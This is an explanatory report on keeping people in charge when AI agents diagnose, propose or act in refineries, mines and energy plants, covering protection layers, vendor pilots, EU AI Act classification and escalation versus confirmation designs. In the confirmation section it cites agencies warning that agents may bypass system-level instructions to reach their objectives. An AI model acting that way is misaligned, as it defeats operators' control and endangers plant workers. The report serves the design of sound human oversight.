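# Human oversight of AI agents in plants, mines and energy assets: when outputs are escalated and when actions need confirmation

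## How industrial sites are kept safe, and what AI agents do in them

Refineries, chemical works, gas platforms, power stations and mines handle materials and energy that can kill people when something goes wrong. Their owners have long used automatic control for routine operation and relied on people for cases that automation handles badly. They are now introducing AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can call tools, send messages or change settings. In a control room, an agent may diagnose a fault, recommend a change to the process, or make the change itself.

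Two designs keep people in charge of safety when AI agents work at industrial sites. In escalation, an output or a situation goes to a named, qualified person, who then has to respond. In confirmation, the system holds a proposed action until an authorised person approves it. How much safety depends on either design varies with the other safeguards that could keep a fault from injuring someone, and most sites have many of these.

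### The layers of protection

The lowest layer consists of field devices, which are the sensors that measure pressure, temperature, flow and level, and the valves, pumps and motors that change them. The layer above is the control system, the computers and instruments that run the process in normal operation. It reads the sensors continuously and moves the valves to hold each measurement at a target value, called the setpoint. It mostly needs no help. Vimal Kapur, chief executive of the control-system maker Honeywell, said in November 2026 that refineries, hospitals and data centres run themselves "maybe 95%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). This was a conference remark, not a measurement, but few people in the industry would find it odd.

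When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds and the operator must find the cause and respond. This is the only safety layer before an emergency that fails if a person misunderstands the situation.

If the operator does not succeed, the safety instrumented system takes over. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it automatically brings the process to a safe state, meaning a condition in which the hazard in question cannot develop. It is deliberately crude and does not try to keep production going. Restarting a large unit after a trip (an automatic shutdown) can take days, so operators have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem before a trip occurs. The next layer is relief devices, such as spring-loaded valves that open at a set pressure and need neither electricity nor software. The last layer is emergency response, which includes gas detection,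 fire water and evacuation. By then the accident has happened, and the aim is to reduce the number of people exposed to it.

Engineers count a safeguard as a protection layer only if it can stop the accident sequence without relying on whatever caused the sequence or on the other safeguards. This independence lets them multiply the layers' failure rates. Suppose the operator misses one alarm in 10 and the automatic trip fails once in 100 demands. If the two are independent, both fail together once in 1,000 demands. But if a single broken sensor can disable both, the rates can't simply be multiplied, and the true figure may be close to the failure rate of that sensor.

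### A separator that fills up

An oil-and-gas separator shows how the layers work. It is a closed steel vessel that receives a mixture of oil, water and gas from the wells. The gas rises and leaves through a pipe at the top, towards a compressor. The liquid settles and drains through a valve at the bottom. A controller opens and closes that valve to hold the liquid level at its setpoint, such as halfway up the vessel.

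Suppose the drain valve now sticks shut while liquid keeps arriving, so the level rises. If nothing stops it, the liquid reaches the gas outlet and flows on to the compressor, which can compress gas but not liquid. A slug of liquid can break the compressor's internal parts and seals, and flammable gas then escapes close to hot surfaces and electrical equipment.

The high-level alarm shows the operator only that the level has passed a mark. The operator has to find the cause, which might be the stuck valve, a surge from the wells or a faulty sensor, and then respond by opening a bypass around the valve, throttling back the wells or sending someone out to look. A second level sensor higher up the vessel, which is part of the safety instrumented system, sets off the trip, which closes the inlet and stops the compressor whatever the cause. The relief valve is little use at first because it opens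 on pressure, and the pressure can stay normal while the level rises.

Suppose liquid arrives at 1 cubic metre a minute, and the vessel has room for 5 cubic metres between the setpoint and the alarm, 6 more up to the trip, and 3 more up to the gas outlet. The alarm sounds 5 minutes after the valve sticks and the trip acts at 11 minutes, so the operator has 6 minutes between the two. If the trip fails, liquid enters the gas pipe at 14 minutes. The process safety time, which is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nothing is done, is therefore about 14 minutes.

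A different fault, in the level sensor itself, shows why safeguards should be independent. If the sensor freezes at halfway, the controller detects no error to correct, an alarm that reads the same sensor stays silent, and the operator sees a steady, normal level. Only the trip, which doesn't rely on that sensor, can still act. An AI agent might also help here, because software that compares the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it could detect that some liquid is unaccounted for. An agent that used only the level reading would miss the fault too.

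Mines follow the same pattern with other hazards. US rules for underground coal mines require the methane monitor on a cutting machine to warn workers at 1 per cent methane and to cut the machine's power automatically at 2 per cent.

### Where the software sits

Engineers also use the Purdue model, which sorts a site's computers and networks by their distance from the physical process. In guidance written with seven other bodies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, used the model to show where AI fits. Level 0 contains the field devices. Level 1 contains the local controllers, such as the one that works the separator's drain valve. Level 2 contains the supervisory system and screens for one unit or line. Level 3 contains the systems that serve the whole site, including the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's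 business networks.

According to the agencies, predictive machine-learning models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, where they detect anomalies or forecast when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, typically work at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

Products have begun to bring language models into the control room. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* (2026) describes a tool that combines language models with live site data to advise operators. With such a tool, the person who answers the separator's alarm also sees a language model's output.

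### Agents that inform, propose and act

Oversight depends more on what happens to the agent's conclusion than on the agent's level. Some agents only inform. For example, an agent might report that the liquid will probably reach the alarm level in seven minutes and that the drain valve looks stuck, and a person decides what to do next. Other agents propose a specific change, such as a lower setpoint or less flow from the wells, and a person decides whether to make it. A third kind makes the change itself.

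Most of the products on sale seem to be the kind that informs operators. Honeywell (2026) announced the commercial launch of Experion Operations Assistant in March and said that the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies had piloted it. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, the tool predicted potential alarm incidents up to 10 minutes ahead, according to *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), an article that Honeywell supplied to a trade site. A smaller vendor, ControlRooms, sells four agents. One detects anomalies before conventional alarms fire, one advises on troubleshooting, one records operators' observations by voice or text, and one drafts the shift handover summary. The company says its technology is in more than 30 plants, in a release published by Chemical Online as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*.

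There is no sharp line between informing an operator and proposing an action. Honeywell's assistant offers "guided responses", and ControlRooms' advisory agent offers solutions based on the plant's engineering documents and operating procedures. An operator who sees a suggested fix during an alarm is already looking at a proposal, whatever the vendor calls it.

Refining and mining provide clearer examples of AI that proposes actions. The Dangote refinery near Lagos is to be the first site for Forge Plant Cognition, a Honeywell platform that looks for developing equipment failures and production bottlenecks and recommends corrective actions to engineers. allAfrica's *Nigeria: Dangote Refinery Targets $60m Saving* (2026) gives the expected benefit as more than 29 cents a barrel, or over $60 million a year at full capacity, before costs, based on a preliminary assessment made before the system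 had run there. David Bird, the refinery's chief executive, explained the choice in terms of performance and value, and the published case for the platform is likewise about margins, downtime and skills. In mining, BHP announced in 2023 that a system built with Microsoft would give AI recommendations to operators at the ore-processing plants of its Escondida copper mine in Chile, who adjust the variables themselves to recover more copper.

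Accuracy is one reason so much of this AI only gives advice, according to Honeywell's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu. He said customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy, while the most advanced general AI models "could be at 85%", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*. Taken literally, that is one error per million outputs, compared with 150,000. The comparison is striking coming from a seller, but the figures are not exact, because accuracy depends on the task.

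### The Ruwais trial

The best-known case of an agent that acts on a hazardous process is at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemicals company Borouge makes plastics. Borouge and Honeywell announced the project in June 2025 as a step towards an AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation (*Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE*, 2025). They ran trials that year, and in January 2026 Borouge reported that it had completed a proof of concept in a live production environment (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). Honeywell (2026) launched the product, Experion Cognition, in June 2026 and said it would go on sale in the third quarter. The trial is usually misdated to that month.

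Honeywell describes Experion Cognition as a control-system platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Its agents look for developing abnormal situations and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. According to Ford, an agent at Ruwais "autonomously identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight" in closed loop, meaning that the software sends its decisions straight to the equipment and reads the result, with no person in between. On the separator, a closed-loop agent would detect the rising level and throttle the wells itself.

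Borouge said the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, reduce downtime by 20 per cent and lower operating costs by up to 15 per cent. It also said the technology enhances process safety, but gave no figure.

Honeywell's claim most directly relevant to safety is that in "multiple pilots" the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. The company does not tie this figure to Ruwais, and gives it right after mentioning Operations Assistant, one of the platform's features. ChemXplore gives the same figure for the Chevron and TotalEnergies pilots of that assistant. The figure may well describe the advisory tool, in which case it is little evidence about the agent that acted. Honeywell's launch release also gives no rate of false predictions or missed alarms. Without those rates, an average lead time is hard to judge, because a system that warned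 constantly would be early for every real event.

Even so, a few minutes can matter a great deal. In the separator example, a warning 5 minutes before the alarm would give the operator 11 minutes before the trip instead of 6. A 10-minute warning would be possible only if the valve had shown signs of sticking beforehand, since the alarm comes 5 minutes after it sticks. Early warning helps most with faults that develop slowly, and sudden faults may leave no time for it.

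Honeywell also plans to use the time saved for "increasing the operator's scope of responsibilities", according to its launch release, which says the platform helps less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. The company presents this as an answer to retirements and a shortage of skilled staff, which are real problems. Kapur makes a related argument, that automation has grown so complex over 50 years that a "human cannot keep up" with it, though Lichtenberg notes that Honeywell sells both the automation and the AI layer on top of it. But an operator who gets ten more minutes per upset while watching three times as many vessels, with less experience of each, may be no better at catching an agent's mistakes, and could be worse.

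It is unclear whether Experion Cognition went on sale on schedule. Honeywell's announcements that autumn were about related products and were more cautious. Forge Cognition, a version for buildings released in October, has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the company has kept the autonomous mode switched off. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, Venkatarayalu expected that to last "probably next two to three years", after which customers would decide for themselves. He added that he would not deploy the agents without his control system in place. It seems a little odd that the same company let an agent correct upsets in a live petrochemical plant while withholding autonomy from office heating. The reason may be that the plant agent was a pilot supervised by the vendor's engineers, while Forge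 Cognition is a product anyone can buy.

Neither company says in these announcements which actions the agent at Ruwais could take alone, which needed an operator's approval, how far it could move a setpoint, or what it did if the operator didn't answer. Ford argues that a site should write down which steps an AI system can only suggest, which it can carry out, and when it has to yield to people or to the older automation, but gives none of the rules that applied in the pilot. "Minimal operator oversight" could describe an operator who approved each correction with one click, one who only watched the corrections, or one who was busy with another unit.

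## Which outputs of an agent are safety-relevant

A busy AI agent may produce hundreds of outputs in a shift, most of them about energy use, product quality or routine records. A site can't send them all to an engineer or hold them all for approval, so it has to pick out the safety-relevant ones. An output is safety-relevant if it could change a decision or action that protection from serious harm depends on. Outputs here include what the agent reports, what it does and what it fails to report.

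The definition covers correct outputs as well as wrong ones. A true warning that the separator is filling up is safety-relevant because the operator may throttle the wells in response. The definition also covers omissions, as well as decisions that someone makes months later.

An agent's output should count as safety-relevant only if someone can name the harm, the safeguard against it, and how the output affects that safeguard. Without this test, the definition would cover almost everything, since even a badly planned staff rota might leave an operator tired, and a tired operator might miss an alarm. Under the test, a rota counts if it leaves the control room below its minimum crew, but not if it only gives someone an unpopular shift.

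### Purpose, consequence and reliance

Three questions help to sort outputs, and a yes to any of them is enough.

- **Purpose:** is the output meant to protect people?
- **Consequence:** could it endanger people if it were wrong, late or missing?
- **Reliance:** does someone act on it, or check less because of it?

Purpose is the easiest to establish, since the vendor's documents usually state it, but it misses many safety-relevant outputs. Suppose an agent recommends running the separator fuller to improve production, and the new setpoint takes up 2 of the 5 cubic metres between the old setpoint and the alarm. If the drain valve then sticks, liquid reaches the gas pipe after 12 minutes instead of 14. The recommendation was not meant as a protective measure, but the consequence test identifies it as safety-relevant because it shortens the process safety time.

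The consequence test is harder to apply to advice, because a person stands between the output and the equipment, and one can always argue that the operator would notice a mistake. Reliance matters because operators who depend on an output may stop checking it. For example, a production dashboard might compare flow into a separator with flow out. If it shows missing liquid earlier than anything else the operators have, they may stop making their own hourly comparison after a few months. The dashboard has then replaced a human check, even though the vendor never sold it as a safeguard and an error in it doesn't move any valves.

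Reliance is one way a failure can have consequences, but it deserves a separate test because it depends on the habits of control room staff, which can change while the software stays the same.

### Tracing an output to the hazard analysis

Most hazardous sites can check these answers against the hazard analysis they already have. In a hazard analysis, a team of engineers and operators goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, level, pressure or temperature were higher or lower than intended. For each scenario, the team records the cause, the harm and the safeguards. For the separator, they would record a stuck drain valve as the cause, a gas release at the compressor as the harm, and the automatic trip and the operator's response to the high-level alarm as the safeguards.

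To trace how an output could affect safety, site staff first write down what the agent produces and how it could be wrong, late or missing. They then look for scenarios in which such a failure could start an accident or weaken a safeguard. Finally, they ask the people who use the output what they do with it and what they would do without it.

If an agent that forecasts the separator's level fails to predict a rise, the alarm still sounds, but an operator who has learned to trust the forecast may take the alarm for a sensor fault. If operators used to miss one alarm in 10 and now miss three in 10, and the trip fails once in 100 demands, both safeguards now fail together three times in 1,000 demands instead of once. The forecast is therefore safety-relevant, even though the trip would still stop most of these accidents. The remaining safeguards only affect how urgent an error is.

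An output that matches no scenario in the hazard analysis can normally go through the ordinary channels. But most hazard analyses were written before the agent was introduced, so they have no scenarios that begin with the agent writing a wrong setpoint or reporting a bypassed trip as working. The team has to add such scenarios before it can trust that an output with no match is not safety-relevant.

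### Safety components in EU law

European law contains versions of the purpose and consequence tests, but not of the reliance test. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes extra duties for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14. An industrial agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates and that requires outside assessment, such as certain pressure equipment. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, which here means digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

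*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

Under the purpose route, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) largely decides the classification. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), intended purpose includes what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose marketing promotes them. Borouge said the technology at Ruwais enhances process safety, and the same statement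 in a vendor's European brochure would be evidence of a protective purpose. A plant operator that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk job can itself take on the provider's duties.

Under the consequence route, a system is a safety component if its failure could be dangerous. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. Software that optimises combustion is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating is not, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. Failure includes false negatives, lost function, drift and late outputs. The danger must be more than theoretical.

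The European Union's July amendments keep both parts of that example. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components. But under the next paragraph, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its label. The agent that recommends a fuller separator would therefore still be high-risk if it were called an efficiency tool, provided it met the other conditions for that classification.

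For infrastructure, the European Commission's draft narrows the idea to six safety functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm;
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection whose neglect may directly lead to such harm;
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up;
- controlling or limiting harm;
- mitigating its consequences, for example with a safe stop;
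- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Under the draft guidelines, a system is a safety component "only if" it performs one of these six functions, and in each case it must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with the July amendments, under which it is enough that the system's failure would be dangerous. The amendments' wider wording should prevail because the regulation is law and the guidelines are not binding, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

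On the European Commission's reading, there is also a condition on the operator: an infrastructure system is high-risk only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the combined conditions a "narrow gateway". An operator may keep its designation secret from suppliers and just require compliance in its contracts.

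The infrastructure list includes natural gas production and treatment, but not oil, hydrogen, the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations, or chemical works and mines as such. An agent at an unlisted site could still be high-risk as part of regulated equipment. The European Commission's examples are a system that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown, and one that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures. An agent that only advises a refinery's operators will probably fall outside both categories.

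The European Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's intended use is on the high-risk list. Human involvement can help a provider show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory, which is a ground for exemption, but requiring a human check is not enough on its own to obtain the exemption. Providers also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

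### Dates, and the exception for machinery

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union has postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. The date for infrastructure and the other listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for safety components of regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The standards are still late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are in development.

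According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. New units of an existing model are also exempt if the design stays the same. It is unclear how this will apply to an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying language model twice a year.

The July amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These would cover, for example, a vision system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the whole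 machine.

The guidelines appear to be still in draft, so the examples below could change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, with a consultation due to close on 23 June. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, an AI Act Service Desk page on the Commission's help site, later gave the closing date as 23 July. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

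### The Commission's examples

The examples are the most useful part of the draft but also the most weakly reasoned. The Commission repeats them in *Critical Infrastructure*, a summary for companies from the AI Act Service Desk. All the high-risk examples assume that the user is a critical entity.

| AI system | Draft classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | None given beyond the description |
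| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, so that operators can switch loads | Not high-risk | One precaution among several; does not act by itself |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | Not high-risk | No direct link to harm |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems stay independent |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | Not high-risk | Can only detect |
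| Senses pressure in a drinking-water network | High-risk | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | High-risk | Contributes to the safety of public transport |

The systems in the first two rows are hard to tell apart. Both look for anomalies in a working grid and pass the result to people who decide what to do. In a further example, the European Commission puts anomaly detection outside the high-risk category when a human operator checks the anomalies, because the system only enriches the operator's decision. Enriching a decision is much the same as supporting one. The Commission also counts the warning system's leaving the action to the control centre in its favour, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own rule that human involvement is irrelevant.

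The Commission may be distinguishing the two detectors by how much operators rely on them. On a charitable reading, the control room needs the high-risk detector to decide on a shutdown, while operators could do without the exempt one. That distinction would be sensible, but the provider has to classify the system before selling it, and a control room's reliance on a detector can change within a year even if the software stays the same.

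The Commission also argues that if the warning system wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created". This argument covers only false alarms, and an operator who switches loads in response to one could still do some damage. The more serious failure is a missed event in a control room where operators have come to expect a warning. The Commission itself lists false negatives as failures in its chapter on regulated products. For the imbalance forecasts, the Commission accepts in the draft that errors can affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but still finds no direct link to harm.

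Other examples support different conclusions. A patrol robot is exempt because it can only detect, but a pressure sensor also only detects, and detection is the first of the six safety functions. The translation tool provides no physical protection, but it is high-risk because misunderstandings between people can cause an accident. The same reasoning would cover a misleading message to a grid operator.

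### Whether the scope should be narrow

There are good reasons to keep the legal category small. The EU's legislators amended the definition because they thought the old one was unclear and could cover systems that pose little danger. A provider knows what it built its product to do and can analyse how the product fails, but it can't know how different control rooms will come to use it. Heavy duties on every tool that informs an operator might also lead a utility to go without a useful warning system, leaving people near its equipment less safe.

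The narrow approach is weak because it discounts a safeguard whenever others exist. The European Commission would consider any backup that could prevent the harm when deciding whether an infrastructure system is a safety component. A well-designed plant nearly always has a backup, such as the trip that backs up the separator's alarm. If each safeguard could be discounted because another exists, a plant with four safeguards might have none that counted, even though its safety calculation depends on all four.

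The critical-entity condition has even less to do with danger. Two gas-treatment plants can run the same agent on identical separators, but the agent counts as high-risk only at the plant that its government has designated a critical entity. The condition makes sense if the aim is to protect essential supplies, but the designation doesn't change the danger to workers near the equipment.

On balance, a narrow legal scope is defensible for deciding which products need certification, but it is a poor guide to which outputs a site should worry about, because it leaves out most of the advisory agents now on sale. A site does better to treat a high-risk classification as enough to put an agent on its own list, and then apply the three tests to everything else the agent produces.

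### Maintenance and paperwork

Changes to maintenance schedules can be among an agent's most dangerous outputs, even though they never appear on a control-room screen. Suppose a maintenance agent, told to reduce cost, changes a relief valve's inspection from every two years to every four. A valve that has jammed shut goes unnoticed until someone tests it or the pressure rises. If such valves jam at a small, steady rate of λ per year and each inspection finds and repairs the fault, the average chance that the valve won't work when needed is about λT/2, where T is the number of years between inspections. If λ is 0.01 per year, the agent's change doubles that chance from about 1% to about 2%.

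The risk increases further if the agent applies the same logic to the valves that carry out the automatic trip. If the trip and the relief valve each failed once in 100 demands and both rates double, the chance that both fail together rises from one in 10,000 to four in 10,000. This assumes that the failures are independent. A faulty rule in the agent could delay both inspections for years, which would link the failures and make a joint failure more likely still.

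The planner who approves the new schedule may see several hundred changes at once, with nothing to distinguish this one. The draft guidelines do not make clear how to classify such an agent. Detecting a need for inspection can be a safety function, yet the European Commission exempts the pipeline tool because other safety systems still work independently. That reason does not hold here, because the agent decides when those systems are checked. The output is clearly safety-relevant by the tests of consequence and reliance.

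A summary can cause harm by leaving something out, even if everything in it is true. For example, a supervisor might ask an agent to summarise the day's log before allowing welding near the compressor. The log contains one raised gas reading from the early afternoon, followed by several normal ones, and the agent leaves out the raised reading as an outlier. The supervisor signs the permit, but would have asked for a new gas test if the summary had included that reading.

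Summaries have to leave things out, but an omission is safety-relevant if the reader would reasonably expect to see the item and might have decided differently on seeing it. The hazard analysis helps the site list such items in advance, such as gas readings above a set level, bypassed trips, silenced alarms and overdue tests. The site can then check a summary for completeness as well as accuracy. Under the July amendments, the exclusion for user assistance covers only non-safety matters, so a vendor could not rely on it for a summariser that handles gas readings taken before welding.

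A shift-handover note can pass the same risk to the next crew. Suppose a technician has bypassed the separator's level trip for a test, and the agent's draft reads "level trip tested" without mentioning that the bypass is still in place. The new crew thinks it has two safeguards when it has one. If operators miss one alarm in 10, the chance of an accident when the drain valve sticks is now one in 10, but the crew believes it is one in 1,000. The note is dangerous because it gives the crew no reason to be more careful than usual.

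Failures of this kind caused deaths before anyone used AI to write the notes. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the night shift started a pump, apparently unaware that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance. The public inquiry concluded that gas had probably leaked from where the valve had been. The explosion and fires killed 167 people.

### When the agent is silent

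An agent that reports nothing may have checked the data and found no fault, missed a fault, or lost its connection. On many screens, these three cases would look the same.

Operators can reasonably take some reassurance from an agent's silence. Suppose a fault is developing in one shift out of 100, and the agent detects 80 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. When it stays silent, the chance that a fault is developing falls to about one in 500. But the 80 per cent is an average over many kinds of fault. An agent that depends on a frozen level sensor detects none of the faults that sensor would have shown, so its silence is no evidence that those faults are absent.

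An agent's silence becomes safety-relevant once someone checks less because of it. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or silence without enough checking, makes it likely. Vendors' documents won't show that it has happened. A supervisor can find out by asking operators which trends they used to look at every hour and no longer do, or by switching the agent off for a quiet shift and noting which checks they resume. If operators resume a check, they had been relying on the agent for it, and the agent's silence about the fault that check is meant to catch belongs on the site's list of safety-relevant outputs.

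## Escalation and confirmation as two different designs

Once a site has listed an agent's safety-relevant outputs, it still has to decide what a person does about each one. It can use escalation, confirmation or both. The two designs fail in different ways and neither can replace the other, though people often call both "human in the loop".

### The two definitions

Escalation means passing an output or situation to a named, qualified person who must respond, so an urgent message that nobody has a duty to answer is not an escalation. A qualified person has the competence, authority and availability to decide the matter, so even the company's best compressor engineer does not qualify when unavailable. The site has to specify in writing what the person must do and how quickly, such as checking the level gauge within two minutes.

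Confirmation means holding a proposed action until an authorised person approves it. The proposal must be specific enough that the agent isn't left to choose the method, so "halve the flow from the wells" is acceptable but "reduce the level" is not. The agent must also be unable to lift the hold, and telling a language model to ask first does not ensure this. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents built on such models may bypass system-level instructions in order to achieve their objectives. The hold should therefore be built into the software that controls access to the equipment.

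*Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, an industry manifesto by van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, also calls for separating the agent's recommendation from its execution with a validation step. If software does the validating, it can reject a setpoint outside the vessel's limits, so the operator sees fewer bad proposals. But this isn't confirmation, because no person approves the action.

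| | Escalation | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A condition or output that meets a trigger | The agent proposes an action that the site has put on hold |
| What passes to the person | A problem, with the evidence for it | A yes-or-no choice about one action |
| Who may answer | The named person on duty, or a named deputy | Anyone with authority to approve that action |
| What happens meanwhile | The process runs on under its normal controls | The action waits, but the process runs on |
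| Default on silence | Usually, the message goes to the next person | Usually, the action stays on hold |
| Typical failure | Nobody sends or answers the message | Someone approves without thinking |

Confirmation does not protect against an agent's failure to propose a necessary action. If the agent misses a rising level in a separator, the operator receives no request. Escalation, by contrast, can miss harmful actions the agent does take, because an agent with access to the controls can make a change that meets no escalation trigger, and nobody will know until the process responds.

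### Notification, veto and stopping work

A notification informs someone of an event and requires nothing of them. Many so-called escalations are notifications, such as an email to a shared mailbox that six engineers can read but none has to answer.

Under a time-limited veto, the agent announces an action and carries it out unless someone objects in time. If the operator is out of the room, the agent will move a valve that it would leave alone under a confirmation system, even though both systems can show the same proposal and the same two buttons on screen.

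Many industrial companies also give every worker the right to stop a job that looks unsafe, whether or not the agent has sent a message. This is valuable because it covers cases that nobody foresaw, but it only works if someone notices the danger unprompted. A site can't count it as confirmation, because the work goes ahead until someone intervenes.

### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, distinguished approving from vetoing in its scale of ten levels of automation. As later authors usually word the scale, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. At level 7 it acts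 and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

Confirmation is level 5 of the scale and the veto window is level 6. Escalation has no level of its own, because the middle levels assume that the computer has an action to suggest, and an agent may escalate because it has none. Engineers working on undersea manipulators at the time distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer work on a task together, from trading control, where one hands the task to the other. Escalation is closer to trading, and the person has a duty to take the task.

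The scale also refers only to "the human", which could mean a trainee or the plant manager. David Kaber of North Carolina State University has reported a similar criticism that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An agent on the separator might read the sensors and diagnose the stuck valve by itself, then suggest a remedy but have no power to apply it. The same agent can need both confirmation and escalation, because confirmation restricts only the last stage, while escalation is mainly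 for failures in the middle two, when the agent can't explain the readings or has no safe action to suggest.

Aviation researchers use a simpler pair of terms. Under management by consent, the automation can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start an action on its own, and the pilot steps in if necessary. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and pilots cited control most often as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not very critical.

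This change in preference makes sense for unimportant tasks. It is more worrying when time pressure and workload cause it, because a plant upset brings both. Operators who want confirmation on a quiet shift may want the agent to act without it during an emergency, when a wrong action could do the most damage. The survey measured pilots' preferences, not their performance. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether 30 Boeing 757 pilots could make informed decisions about the automation's proposals while flying descents.

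### The separator under each design

As before, the separator's drain valve sticks shut while liquid arrives at 1 cubic metre a minute, so the alarm sounds at 5 minutes and the trip acts at 11. Suppose an agent compares the flow in with the flow out and detects the fault at 2 minutes.

Under escalation, the agent sends the operator the two flow readings, the likely cause and the time left before the trip. The operator must acknowledge within two minutes, then deal with the problem. She phones a technician, who reads the gauge on the vessel and finds the level high and the valve shut. At 7 minutes she opens the bypass around the valve, when the vessel has room for 4 more cubic metres before the trip. If the technician had found a normal level, she would have suspected a flow meter instead. Escalation leaves her free to reject the agent's diagnosis, but she has to do most of the work herself.

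Under confirmation, the agent proposes halving the flow from the wells. The operator approves at 4 minutes, when the vessel has room for 7 cubic metres before the trip. At half a cubic metre a minute, that room lasts another 14 minutes, so the trip would act at 18 minutes instead of 11. But the valve is still stuck, and the screen shows no other request for the operator to answer. If she assumes her approval solved the problem, the trip will still act at 18 minutes. If she never responds to the proposal, the wells keep flowing at the full rate and the trip acts at 11 minutes, as it would have without an agent.

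In a combined design, the agent escalates the problem and the operator confirms the remedy. The agent reports the fault at 2 minutes, and the operator takes charge of it and has the gauge checked. She then chooses between throttling the wells and opening the bypass. The agent prepares the exact change, and the system holds it until she approves. The escalation stays open after that, until someone has dealt with the valve.

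If the gauge check would take too long, the operator can approve the throttling first and use the extra minutes for the diagnosis. This works because throttling is easy to undo and does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

The combined design gives the operator more work without adding a second layer of protection, because an operator who is busy with another unit will probably miss both the escalation and the request for approval.

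### When nobody answers

Every design needs a default for when nobody answers in time. The system can hold, act, go to a safe state or pass the matter to the next person. To choose, a site has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of waiting.

Holding suits changes that can wait. If the agent wants to run the separator fuller or postpone a relief valve's inspection, an unanswered request costs a little money but doesn't reduce safety. Holding is dangerous when the process is already moving towards harm, as when the separator is filling. It can also be dangerous halfway through a sequence, because an agent that has shut one valve and then waits for permission to open the next may leave liquid or pressure trapped between them. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn that abrupt halts can leave physical systems in "undefined or unsafe states". The approval should therefore cover the whole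 sequence, or the system should pause only at points where the plant can safely remain.

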